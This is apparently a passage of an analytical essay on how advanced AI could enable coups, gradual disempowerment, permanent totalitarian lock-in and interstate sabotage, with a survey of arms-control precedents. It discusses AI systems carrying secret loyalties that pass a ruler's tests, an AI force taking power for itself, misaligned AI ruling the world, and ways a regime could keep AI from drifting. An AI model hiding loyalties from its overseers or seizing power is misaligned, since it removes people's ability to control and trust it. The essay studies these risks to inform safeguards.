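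The remaining factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Suppose one company's systems are a year ahead of everyone else's, and three executives can run a million copies without telling anyone. They would have more planners, hackers and weapons designers than most governments, and no human staff to object. This risk doesn't depend on anyone holding office or commanding an army at the start.

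The proposed safeguards address each factor. Developers should train AI to refuse to help anyone carry out a coup, including heads of state and the developers' own executives. Independent auditors should check AI systems for secret loyalties, and strong security should make the systems hard to tamper with during training. Companies should publish what their systems can do and share powerful capabilities with several institutions, so that a legislature or court doesn't have weaker tools than the executive branch. Armies should buy AI systems from several suppliers.

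Using several suppliers helps only if their systems are independent. Suppose three suppliers each have a 5% chance of delivering systems secretly loyal to the same plotter, who needs at least two of the three. The plotter's chance of getting them is about 0.7% if the systems are independent, but would be close to 5% if all three suppliers built on the same underlying model.

Legal rules are also easy to ignore. South Korean law required a full cabinet meeting before martial law, and Yoon left out seven members. People in the chain of command then acted as a second safeguard. An automated force needs an equivalent that the president can't switch off, such as a requirement that the legislature also authorise any deployment inside the capital. A government planning a coup would want to remove this requirement first, so it is safest to adopt it while nobody in power has such plans.

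### Governments that live on something other than work

Taxpayers, like soldiers, can limit a government. Suppose a state gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If half the workforce goes on strike, the state loses 30% of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If taxes on wages supplied only 10%, the same strike would cost it 5%.

Oil-rich states are the closest existing comparison. Several Gulf monarchies collect no income tax and have used oil money to pay for generous public services and large security forces. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil states were 50% more likely than others to have autocratic governments, a gap that had opened since about 1980. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute that oil explains this. They followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil or minerals did not generally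 make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

AI might reduce citizens' power over their government more than oil has, because even an oil state needs workers and soldiers. In late 1978 strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off much of the shah's revenue, and in February 1979 his army declared itself neutral. Automated oil fields would not have gone on strike, nor would an automated army have declared itself neutral unless someone had designed it to.

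Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because revolts and strikes threatened them. Machines that replaced workers would make strikes harmless, and AI surveillance would make revolts easier to prevent. He notes that even feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food, whereas elites with these machines would have little material reason to pay for schools, health care or a basic income.

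His most striking example is a wealthy family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays wages, and spends the profits on food and servants, and the government taxes nearly every step. If the family converted the factory to make robots, and the robots farmed its land and did the housework, it would no longer need to buy or sell much. The government would then have few transactions to tax at a time when unemployed people needed more help.

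Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. It depends on human-level AI, capable robots and a government that lets the family keep everything. As long as it remained willing and able to collect, a state could tax land, factories or computing power instead of transactions, though this would be much easier to arrange before the owners had their own robot guards.

He also considers what would happen if advanced AI became cheap enough for anyone to run. The leading companies would then lose much of their power to threaten customers and foreign governments. But cheap AI would replace workers just as well as expensive AI, so people would still lose bargaining power.

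### Disempowerment without a plot

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control to AI without anyone planning a takeover. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to function. AI could remove that need and then weaken people's ability to steer.

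An economy might come to need fewer people through decisions that each look sensible to the person making them. Suppose two companies compete, and one replaces its managers with AI that decides faster and costs less. The other must do the same or lose customers. Both then lobby against rules that would slow them down, using profits that no longer depend on human workers. As wages shrink, people have less money to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. The government comes to rely on taxing AI profits, so it responds more to the companies than to voters.

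Labour's share of income would have to fall a long way before this happens. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% of American national income, where it has stayed for more than a century despite electricity, cars and computers. Their argument depends on AI, unlike those technologies, being able to do nearly all jobs, old and new. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause in that progress would give governments time to respond.

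Competition also does not always prevent regulation. Governments banned child labour even though factories that employed children had lower costs than those that didn't. A similar law might require judges or police officers to be human. But the governments that banned child labour needed healthy recruits and faced pressure from workers, and in this scenario that pressure would be fading.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible". This is more plausible late in the process than early on, because citizens could still change course while they had votes, savings and jobs. Once they had lost all three, they would have to rely on the goodwill of the people or AI systems running the economy. A gradual process gives people many chances to stop it, but they may not recognise the last one.

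### Technicians, rebels and machines that disobey

An army of robots would still need people to build, repair and supply it, including technicians and workers in chip factories and power stations. These people could refuse to help. A few dozen engineers who understood the control software might have more leverage than a regiment of soldiers would.

However, a smaller group is easier to buy. If 5,000 technicians replaced 100,000 soldiers, the ruler could pay each of them 20 times a soldier's wage for the same total. A technician who charges a drone also doesn't have to look at the people it will attack. Most importantly, a lack of supplies takes time to have an effect. Yoon's attempt lasted six hours, and drones that were already charged and armed could have flown all night after every technician had gone home. Dependence on technicians therefore protects much better against decades of unpopular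 rule than against a quick coup.

Cheap drones might also arm the opposition, and Myanmar provides some evidence for this. After the 2021 coup, rebels there dropped bombs from modified commercial drones, which helped them capture many army posts in late 2023. One reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argued that a hostile population can deny its rulers most of a territory's resources, and that no number of robots can secure its mines unless the government is willing to kill or expel the inhabitants. Others in the discussion disagreed.

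The army then acquired more drones and jammers, and by 2025 it had retaken several towns. Once a state has learned to use a weapon, it can usually buy more of it than rebels can. Fighting back with drones would also mean giving up peaceful resistance, which in Chenoweth and Stephan's data succeeded about twice as often as violent resistance. A ruler who gets his income from automated industry might also be more willing to kill or expel people, because he would no longer need them as workers.

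The last objection is that an AI force might not obey the ruler, which would make autocracies less secure. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Veitch (2025) argues that authoritarian states are as likely as democracies to lose control of autonomous AI. A reader who commented on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that conspirators would make it very easy for the AI to take power for itself, because they would have to trust it to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to supervise it.

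This should worry a careful dictator, but he would compare the machines with the people they replaced. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and insiders removed 205 of them. If a ruler thinks his generals have a 3% chance of overthrowing him each year, he may accept an AI system that he thinks has a 1% chance of turning on him. His 1% estimate may be wrong, though, because a system with a secret loyalty would pass his tests.

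An AI force that disobeyed a dictator would not necessarily help his subjects. The soldiers who held back in Leipzig and Seoul had families and neighbours who might have been in the crowd. A machine that malfunctioned, or pursued some aim of its own, would have no such reason to spare anyone. Better methods for making AI follow orders would reduce that danger, but they would work just as well for a dictator unless the machines also had to obey the law.

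## Rule that outlasts its founders and its rivals

No totalitarian regime has yet lasted a century. Nazi rule ended after 12 years and Soviet rule after 74, and the Kim family has governed North Korea for 78 years so far. Including the Khmer Rouge's four years, three of these regimes ended in a combined 168 years of rule, so they ended at a rate of about 1.8% a year. At that rate, half of such regimes would fall within 39 years, and about one in 57 million would last 1,000 years.

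Four hand-picked regimes are a poor sample, and their average is a weak guide to any one of them. North Korea's 78 years so far are consistent with a yearly chance of ending of either 1% or 0.07%. A regime would have a 46% chance of lasting that long at the first rate and a 95% chance at the second, which is low enough to give it an even chance of lasting 1,000 years.

The number of successions is a better guide to how far the North Korean regime is from lasting a thousand years. The Kims have managed two, in 1994 and 2011. If each leader rules for about 30 years, the regime needs about 31 more successions to reach its thousandth year. To have an even chance of surviving them all, it could face only about a 2% chance of failure at each one. The regime also needed a Chinese army to save it from defeat in 1950. To last that long, a regime would have to stop depending on its heirs and on its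 neighbours' goodwill.

### Storing a goal for a million years

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most detailed argument that AI could make this kind of rule possible. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. For the argument to hold, somebody must store a goal without errors, AI systems must pursue it faithfully, and those systems must be protected against anything that might stop them.

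Rulers already try to pass on their goals in constitutions and holy books, but a text records little of what its writers thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. A regime's founders could instead spend a long time discussing unusual cases with an AGI, and the regime could then store the whole system as a file. If engineers ever learn to copy a human brain into a computer, the regime could store the founders themselves.

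Files decay, but digital error correction can repair them. In the simplest version, a computer keeps several copies and replaces any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of damage in a year. With three copies, the chance that damage hits a majority in the same year is about 0.03%. With nine, it is about one in 80 million, which leaves roughly a 1% chance of losing the file in a million years. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the regime would have to keep them far enough apart that one earthquake or bomb could not destroy them all.

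### Officials that never change their minds

Today a ruler can delegate only to people, who have aims of their own. With AGI, machines could do every job the regime needs done, including repairing an automated army, which would otherwise depend on human technicians.

But an AI that governs has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several defences against this drift. For hard questions, the regime could start a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it only what it needs to know, and follow its ruling. It could also brief several copies differently and compare their answers. It could periodically reset its working systems to a tested state, and have recently reset copies supervise any system that needs long experience to do its job. If an argument kept corrupting the systems exposed to it, the regime could ban that argument. In the extreme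 case, it could stop all philosophy and technical progress to keep new questions from arising.

Something from outside might also stop the regime. Finnveden and colleagues assume it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. With copies of everything important around the world, a local disaster would pose little threat to it. They cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing a collapse without recovery. At that rate, a civilisation as fragile as ours would have a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. An AI civilisation should do better, because machines don't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid blocked the sun.

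The regime would still have to control the people it rules, and it could assign an AI of roughly human ability to watch each of them. When the paper came out in 2022, renting chips with around as much computing power as a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or some $88,000 a year for one watcher. Watching eight billion people would have cost $700 trillion a year, more than six times the world's output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and two tenfold falls would bring the bill down to $7 trillion, about 6% of today's output. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant regime would need to watch everyone this closely. It might only have to keep others from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power or escaping into space.

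### What the argument assumes

*AGI and Lock-in* depends on these assumptions:

- AGI exists and can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.
- With enough time and money, engineers can make human-level AI pursue a chosen goal reliably.
- Most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution, or one power already dominates the rest.
- The institution wants to keep its power, at least as a means to its other goals.

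Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anybody will build one or that it would be possible as soon as AGI arrives. They allow that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals its founders could never change, and that most people might come to agree about what is good if they thought for long enough. They also allow that stability might take much less effort than they describe.

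They consider the arguments about storage and outside disruption solid, but are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate. Leaving aside interference from alien civilisations, they think a society could more likely than not stay stable for a trillion years. Their more cautious claim is that there is at least a 20% chance that this is feasible.

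They also use an unusual definition of lock-in, in which a feature of civilisation is locked in once much of the uncertainty about how it will turn out has gone. Ord's definition instead requires important features to become almost impossible to change. Their definition covers a dictator who could free his subjects at any time but never will. It also covers a democracy whose citizens have thought hard about their constitution and are very unlikely to want another, so lock-in in this sense need not be tyrannical.

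### From ten years to a thousand

MacAskill takes up this argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have trained an AGI to imitate him closely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person could come into conflict. A government of Stalin copies might be especially unstable. A regime would do better with AI built to pursue only the regime's survival.

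MacAskill also thinks better medicine could keep rulers alive indefinitely. How much this would matter is unclear. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. But Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power before they grow old, whereas Stalin and Mao died in office and their successors changed course.

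He also suggests that rulers could choose their subjects' values. Most new minds would probably be AI systems, whose makers decide what they want, and parents or governments might one day select children's preferences too. A population designed to love its leader would not need watching, because it would contain none of the hidden opponents Kuran describes.

A regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can secure their position for only ten years. They use those years to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone had the means to rule for ever.

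Whether the process would work depends on how the risk changes from one period to the next. Each period is twice as long as the one before. Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and the chance halves each time, to 5%, then 2.5%. They then have about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the chance instead stays at 10% per period, they have a 48% chance of lasting through the first seven periods, or 1,270 years, and a 17% chance of lasting a million years. Such a regime would be extremely durable but would eventually fall. Past dictators also spent their early years making themselves safer, and none of them came close to either path. AI would have to help their successors reduce the risk in ways that purges and secret police did not.

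### Unfaithful machines and unknown shocks

Engineers do not yet know how to make an advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, a difficulty known as the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime seeking permanent rule would face an easier version of it. Human-level AI could be enough for the regime, and because it could ban competing systems, it could use methods too slow and expensive for a company racing its competitors.

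They add that if people keep building more capable systems without solving the alignment problem, misaligned AI would probably rule the world, which would also leave humanity with no way out. A less extreme outcome seems possible, in which AI is useful but never quite trustworthy. A careful dictator would then keep people in the important posts, and those people could still refuse an order.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that machines would keep their values just because they don't die. Clubs, companies, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, he points out, and their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, yet old programs stop working properly. The software comparison is weaker than it looks, because a program's code can stay exactly the same while the computers and other programs around it change. A regime that controlled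 the whole world could prevent such changes in its surroundings, but one that had to keep up with rivals could not, so Hanson's objection is much stronger in a world with several powers.

Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. Their main worry about disruption is computer security, because a hack that would do only local damage in a divided world might do worldwide damage under a highly centralised regime. Error correction doesn't help if every copy of an AI has the same flaw, since an attacker who finds it can defeat all of them, and a majority vote among the copies will confirm the mistake.

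Even the regime's own engineers could not be sure their system was safe. A century without a serious failure would still be compatible with a yearly failure rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. By the same standard, showing that the rate was below 0.07% would take some 4,300 years without a failure. The engineers could simulate crises much faster than real ones unfold, but only crises that a person or an AI had thought of. A claim of permanence would therefore rest on theory for a very long time, although this does not show that the regime would fall.

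### Competition between states

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI and philanthropy, has argued that this century could be the most important in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists lock-in among the weakest points of that argument and calls his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could remove most of what has kept societies changing, including death, the turnover of generations, natural disasters and governments' inability to see what is going on. Competition between states is the exception, because a government with complete control at home can still face attack from abroad, and better technology arms the attacker too.

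A state can freeze its technology only as long as no outsider with better weapons arrives. Finnveden and colleagues recount that Japan almost completely suppressed firearms while it was isolated, but that its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Stagnation is therefore dangerous for any regime with rivals, even though it is the easiest way to prevent drift.

Karnofsky still finds lock-in plausible, because competition might end. One country could get so far ahead that the others no longer mattered, or the major powers could agree to divide up territory and stick to the agreement. Defence could also become so much easier than attack that nobody tried to conquer anyone. He adds that time may favour lock-in, since a free society risks losing its freedom for good every year, while a locked-in one stays as it is. If that risk were 0.1% a year, it would reach 63% over 1,000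 years. A thousand years without a permanent tyranny therefore looks unlikely, by the same arithmetic that makes a thousand-year tyranny look unlikely, provided that permanent tyranny is possible and free societies fail to reduce the yearly risk.

### How one state could pull ahead

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for one actor to dominate all others. A head start doesn't normally produce one. If two economies both grow by 3% a year and one is ten years ahead, the leading economy will be about 34% larger both next year and a century from now.

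The gap widens only if growth speeds up, as it might if AI systems did the research that produces better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a toy example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Suppose an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and a leader is one unit of time ahead of a follower on the same path. The ratio between them is then e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1). The leader is about 20 times larger at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2, although the follower stays one unit of time behind.

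The toy model leaves out copying. A follower that steals the leader's software or hires its engineers can skip some of the development work, much as each side in Ukraine has copied the other's drones. The leader also needs factories and power stations to turn its AI into weapons, and those take time to build. But a lead of a few months could be a large one if AI compressed decades of research into a year or two.

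*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state might gain new drones or cyberweapons that let it dominate others without threatening their nuclear deterrent. Or it might gain a "strategic monopoly" by neutralising that deterrent, for instance by tracking every missile submarine or intercepting every missile. Only a monopoly would clearly remove foreign rivals as a threat to the regime, because a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons can refuse to submit.

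Even a large advantage doesn't guarantee domination. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A more ruthless government might have tried, but it would have had few bombs and would have struggled to occupy a country that size. An automated army would make occupation much easier.

### Whether rivals would sabotage the leader

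Hendrycks, who studies AI safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state began to pull ahead, its rivals would sabotage its most advanced AI projects, at first with covert cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centres. Each power would expect this and hold back. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

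If they are right, a global tyranny is less likely, because the race would stop before anyone won it. But the threat of sabotage deters only if the sabotage would usually succeed. Suppose a government values dominance at 100 units and would lose 20 if rivals wrecked its data centres. A bid for dominance is then worth the risk unless rivals have more than an 83% chance of stopping it. If sabotage would also start a war in which the government would lose 500 units, a 17% chance would be enough to deter it. But the saboteur would suffer in that war too, so it has a reason to hesitate.

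Rivals also have to notice the project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* calls this an observability problem. MIRI, a Californian institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, points out in *Refining MAIM* that plans of this kind assume a stage of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before it is too late. Satellites can see a large data centre, but not a better training method that lets a smaller one do the same work. Once a system exists, its owner can copy it to other sites, so destroying one building may achieve little. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* is also sceptical.

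Another criticism is that the threats could cause the conflict they are meant to prevent. Writing for RAND, an American think tank, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, they consider a threat to sabotage a rival's project "unilateral and coercive". The article replies that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression. That may be a fair moral reply, but it doesn't make a strike on another country's data centres safer.

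The historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* also suggest that such threats are hard to carry out. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries got the bomb. The Stuxnet computer worm did damage Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Threats of sabotage are therefore more credible against a weaker state than against the nuclear powers that lead in AI. Sabotage might delay a bid for dominance, but it can't be relied on to prevent one.

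### Lock-in in one large country

A regime might not need to dominate other countries to last. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which the government of one large country uses surveillance and AI to control its own population indefinitely. It could buy, copy or steal the technology. MacAskill agrees that a single country could do this, and he thinks its rule could last if defence stayed easier than attack or if the country kept a stable share of world power. Nuclear weapons already give defenders some of that advantage, because they deter anyone from invading to free the population. Successful mutual sabotage could also help such a regime by keeping every foreign power from becoming strong enough to overthrow it.

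Some foreign pressure would remain. People could still learn that others lived better elsewhere, which Caplan thinks helped to undermine the Soviet system. The regime might also fall behind economically and have to admit foreign technology, which could have hidden flaws or loyalties. But these pressures work on people, so they would be much weaker if AI systems held every important post and their behaviour did not depend on who was richer.

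Such a regime could be a tyranny with no way out for the people living under it, but it would not by itself prevent civilisation from recovering, because people elsewhere could still replace their rulers. Recovery would be impossible only if the regime expanded or the other major powers became permanent tyrannies too. If there were five major powers, each with an independent 10% chance of locking in a tyranny, the chance that at least one did so would be 41%, but the chance that all five did would be one in 100,000. The real chances would not be independent, since the same technology would reach all five and rulers copy one another. If all five shared the same fate, the chance that they would all be tyrannies, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be as high as 10%.

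### Putting numbers on it

80,000 Hours roughly estimates a chance of about 0.3% that a leader or group will entrench itself in the next century. This multiplies a 25% chance that technology will make entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that a leader or group will then try it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed, which includes gaining a decisive advantage over rivals. The chance of success is the hardest of the three to judge, and the overall estimate changes in proportion to it.

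| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Overall risk over a century |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06%, or 1 in 1,600 |
| 5% | 0.3%, or 1 in 320 |
| 30% | 1.9%, or 1 in 53 |

Someone who considered all three values equally likely should use their average, 12%, which gives an overall risk of 0.75%. Uncertainty about the last factor therefore doesn't justify using the middle row. 80,000 Hours chose a low figure partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, so the estimate would be too low if people relaxed because of it.

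In a 2008 chapter quoted by 80,000 Hours, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 more. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per century, close to the figure from 80,000 Hours. The two estimates are only loosely comparable, because they define the outcome differently and Caplan was thinking more about genetic screening for personality than about AI. Cheap screening would raise his figure to 10% if governments regulated it extensively, but lower it to 3% if parents remained free to choose.

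The number of countries affects his estimate far more. The estimate is 0.1% if that number does not fall over the next 1,000 years, and 25% if it falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall figure of 5% would imply about a one in five chance that the world unites under a single government. Anyone who finds that chance much too high or too low has reason to adjust the 5% accordingly.

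David Althaus, who researches the risks posed by malevolent and fanatical leaders, thinks 80,000 Hours is too optimistic. He was responding to an earlier estimate of about one in 30,000 that a totalitarian regime will control the world indefinitely. He agrees that control of all or even most of the world is very unlikely. But he puts the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will permanently control a significant share of humanity's future considerably higher, perhaps above 1%. He also doubts that other countries would unite against such a regime, because autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as he thinks Russia, China, Iran and North Korea do now.

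Althaus notes that autocracies produce perhaps 20–25% of the world's output, and a naive extrapolation would give them a similar share of the future. That assumes none of them will reform or fall, which is the point in dispute. His point about alliances is stronger, because the low figure from 80,000 Hours depends partly on foreign resistance.

In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill gives a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself, will begin within ten years. His estimate would make the first factor in the 80,000 Hours calculation, a 25% chance that the technology arrives this century, look low, though he is not estimating the chance of tyranny.

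All these numbers are judgements, because nobody has observed a world government or an attempt at AI lock-in, so there is no frequency to calculate. Caplan's version does depend on something observable, the number of countries. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, a trend away from the world government he fears. But only a few of those countries could build the most capable AI, and their number may matter more if a small lead can grow into a decisive one.

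## Weapons that states have restricted or given up

The risk of lock-in also depends on whether governments keep the tools that would make it possible. States have destroyed weapons that took them decades to build, and they banned one weapon before any army had used it widely. They have also cheated on bans and withdrawn from them. Armies most readily gave up the weapons they valued least, which suggests that effective drones will be hard to limit.

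### Bombs, warheads and nerve gas

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six finished bombs and was working on a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ordered engineers to dismantle them. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but de Klerk told the public about the bombs only in March 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compared the enrichment plant's records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing.

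South Africa gave up its nuclear bombs when it no longer had a use for them. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet Union no longer seemed a threat, and the apartheid government wanted to end its isolation as it prepared to negotiate a transfer of power. Some people suspect that it also didn't want Nelson Mandela's party to inherit the bombs. Other governments may be less willing to follow South Africa's example now that Russia has attacked Ukraine, which agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances about its borders.

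The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. The end of the Cold War made this possible, and verification helped. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. But both had far more warheads than they could use, so they were mostly giving up a surplus. India and Pakistan have only about 350 warheads between them, which may still be enough to cause a worldwide famine. To bring the world total down to 350, states would have to destroy 97% of today's warheads.

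Chemical disarmament has been a more complete success. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. That completed the destruction of some 72,000 tonnes that governments had declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, with international inspectors checking the work. The gas attacks of the First World War had left a strong stigma, and generals also had little reason to object to giving the weapons up, because gas drifts with the wind and troops with masks and suits can fight through it.

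Campaigners against autonomous weapons cite blinding lasers most often as a precedent. By 1995 the United States had developed portable lasers that could destroy eyesight, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. That October, governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban has no inspections, yet states have largely complied, probably because their armies give up so little. A soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot them instead, and the ban allows the lasers that armies wanted more, such as rangefinders. This suggests that a ban on autonomous weapons would be most likely to work if it covered a narrow class that armies could do without.

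### Treaties that states broke or left

The Soviet Union helped draft the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in laboratories disguised as civilian research centres. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and the treaty had no inspectors to check that claim. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president admitted its existence in 1992.

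Inspections do not always stop cheating either. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. After the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors to look for what he had hidden. In a statement at the United Nations, Lithuania and other countries cited a growing number of reports that Russian forces use riot-control agents and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine.

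A state can also leave a treaty openly when it feels threatened. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, a decision that ThePrint attributes to Russian threats. They had accepted the ban while an invasion seemed unlikely. About 160 countries remain, but those that left are among the most likely to need mines.

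New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year, but Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty instead. Russia then said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. On-site inspections had stopped in 2020, so neither side can check such a promise as closely as before.

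Bans may still have limited the use and spread of these weapons, despite such failures. Syria used far less gas than its 1,300 tonnes would have allowed, and most countries have never tried to build biological weapons. But a ban that states usually obey may not be enough against a weapon that could do permanent harm. If 20 states could build such a weapon and each had a 1% chance of cheating in a given year, the chance that at least one cheated within ten years would be about 87%.

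### Whether a weapon can be forgotten

Even a successful treaty leaves the knowledge of how to build the weapon, which is why Bostrom says nobody can put a ball back in the urn. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi took the opposite view in their 1995 article *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Tacit knowledge is skill that people can't fully write down and have to learn by practice, usually alongside somebody who already has it. The American bomb designers they interviewed described judgement that took years to acquire. Computer programs could not replace it, because somebody had to know when to trust the programs' results.

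MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if countries stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill would die with the people who had it, and anyone who wanted a bomb would then have to reinvent it. The early British and Soviet programmes offer some support for this. British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the Second World War, yet Britain needed more than five years to make its own after deciding to do so in 1947. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American design, but Soviet scientists still needed about four years after the war to build a bomb.

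The United States stopped making a secret warhead material, code-named Fogbank, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, engineers followed the old records and produced a material that didn't work properly. The original process had depended on an impurity whose importance nobody had recognised. The engineers solved the problem after years of work and tens of millions of dollars in spending.

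A ban on designing nuclear weapons might eventually remove the skill, but reinvention is easier than invention. In the 1960s an American laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in less than three years, though they did not have to build it. Losing the skill would also be slow. If a country had 350 designers, spread evenly between the ages of 30 and 65, and trained no more, half would still be working after 17 years and the last would retire after 35. The ban would have to hold for a generation to remove the skill, and might then give only a few years' warning of rearmament.

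AI models are much harder to uninvent because a model is a file. Training one takes skill, but anyone with the right computer can run it without knowing how its makers trained it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A copy kept for 50 years will work as well as it does today.

The chips are different because the skills needed to make them might well disappear if all advanced chip factories closed for a generation. For many years Intel used a method called "Copy Exactly!", under which each new factory reproduced the equipment and settings of an existing one, including details that seemed irrelevant, because engineers couldn't be sure which details mattered. When TSMC built its first advanced factory in Arizona, it delayed production from 2024 to 2025, blamed a shortage of skilled workers and sent technicians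 from Taiwan. During such a closure, existing chips would also wear out. If 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, half would be gone in about seven years and 88% in 20.

This could apply to the data centres behind the most powerful AI, but hardly to small drones, which need only one modest chip each. It would also require the world to give up advanced chips for every other use. A government can close a nuclear weapons laboratory without hurting hospitals or phone companies, because they need nothing it makes.

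### What governments agreed in Geneva

AI weapons can't be uninvented, so any restraint on them has to come from rules. The main negotiations take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also produced the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reported that the 2021 review conference ended without a conclusive agreement on autonomous weapons.

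An expert group then met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted a report by consensus in early September 2026. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and says that users need to exercise human judgement and control to comply with the law. A few delegations demanded large changes at the last minute. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text, which lost its references to ethics, how weapons are designed, and whether people can predict and explain what the weapons do.

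The text also now covers only international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, instead of all international law. When police use force against protesters in peacetime, human rights law applies instead. A treaty based on the September text might therefore restrain an army at war but do little about the danger Amodei describes, a government that turns drones on its own citizens.

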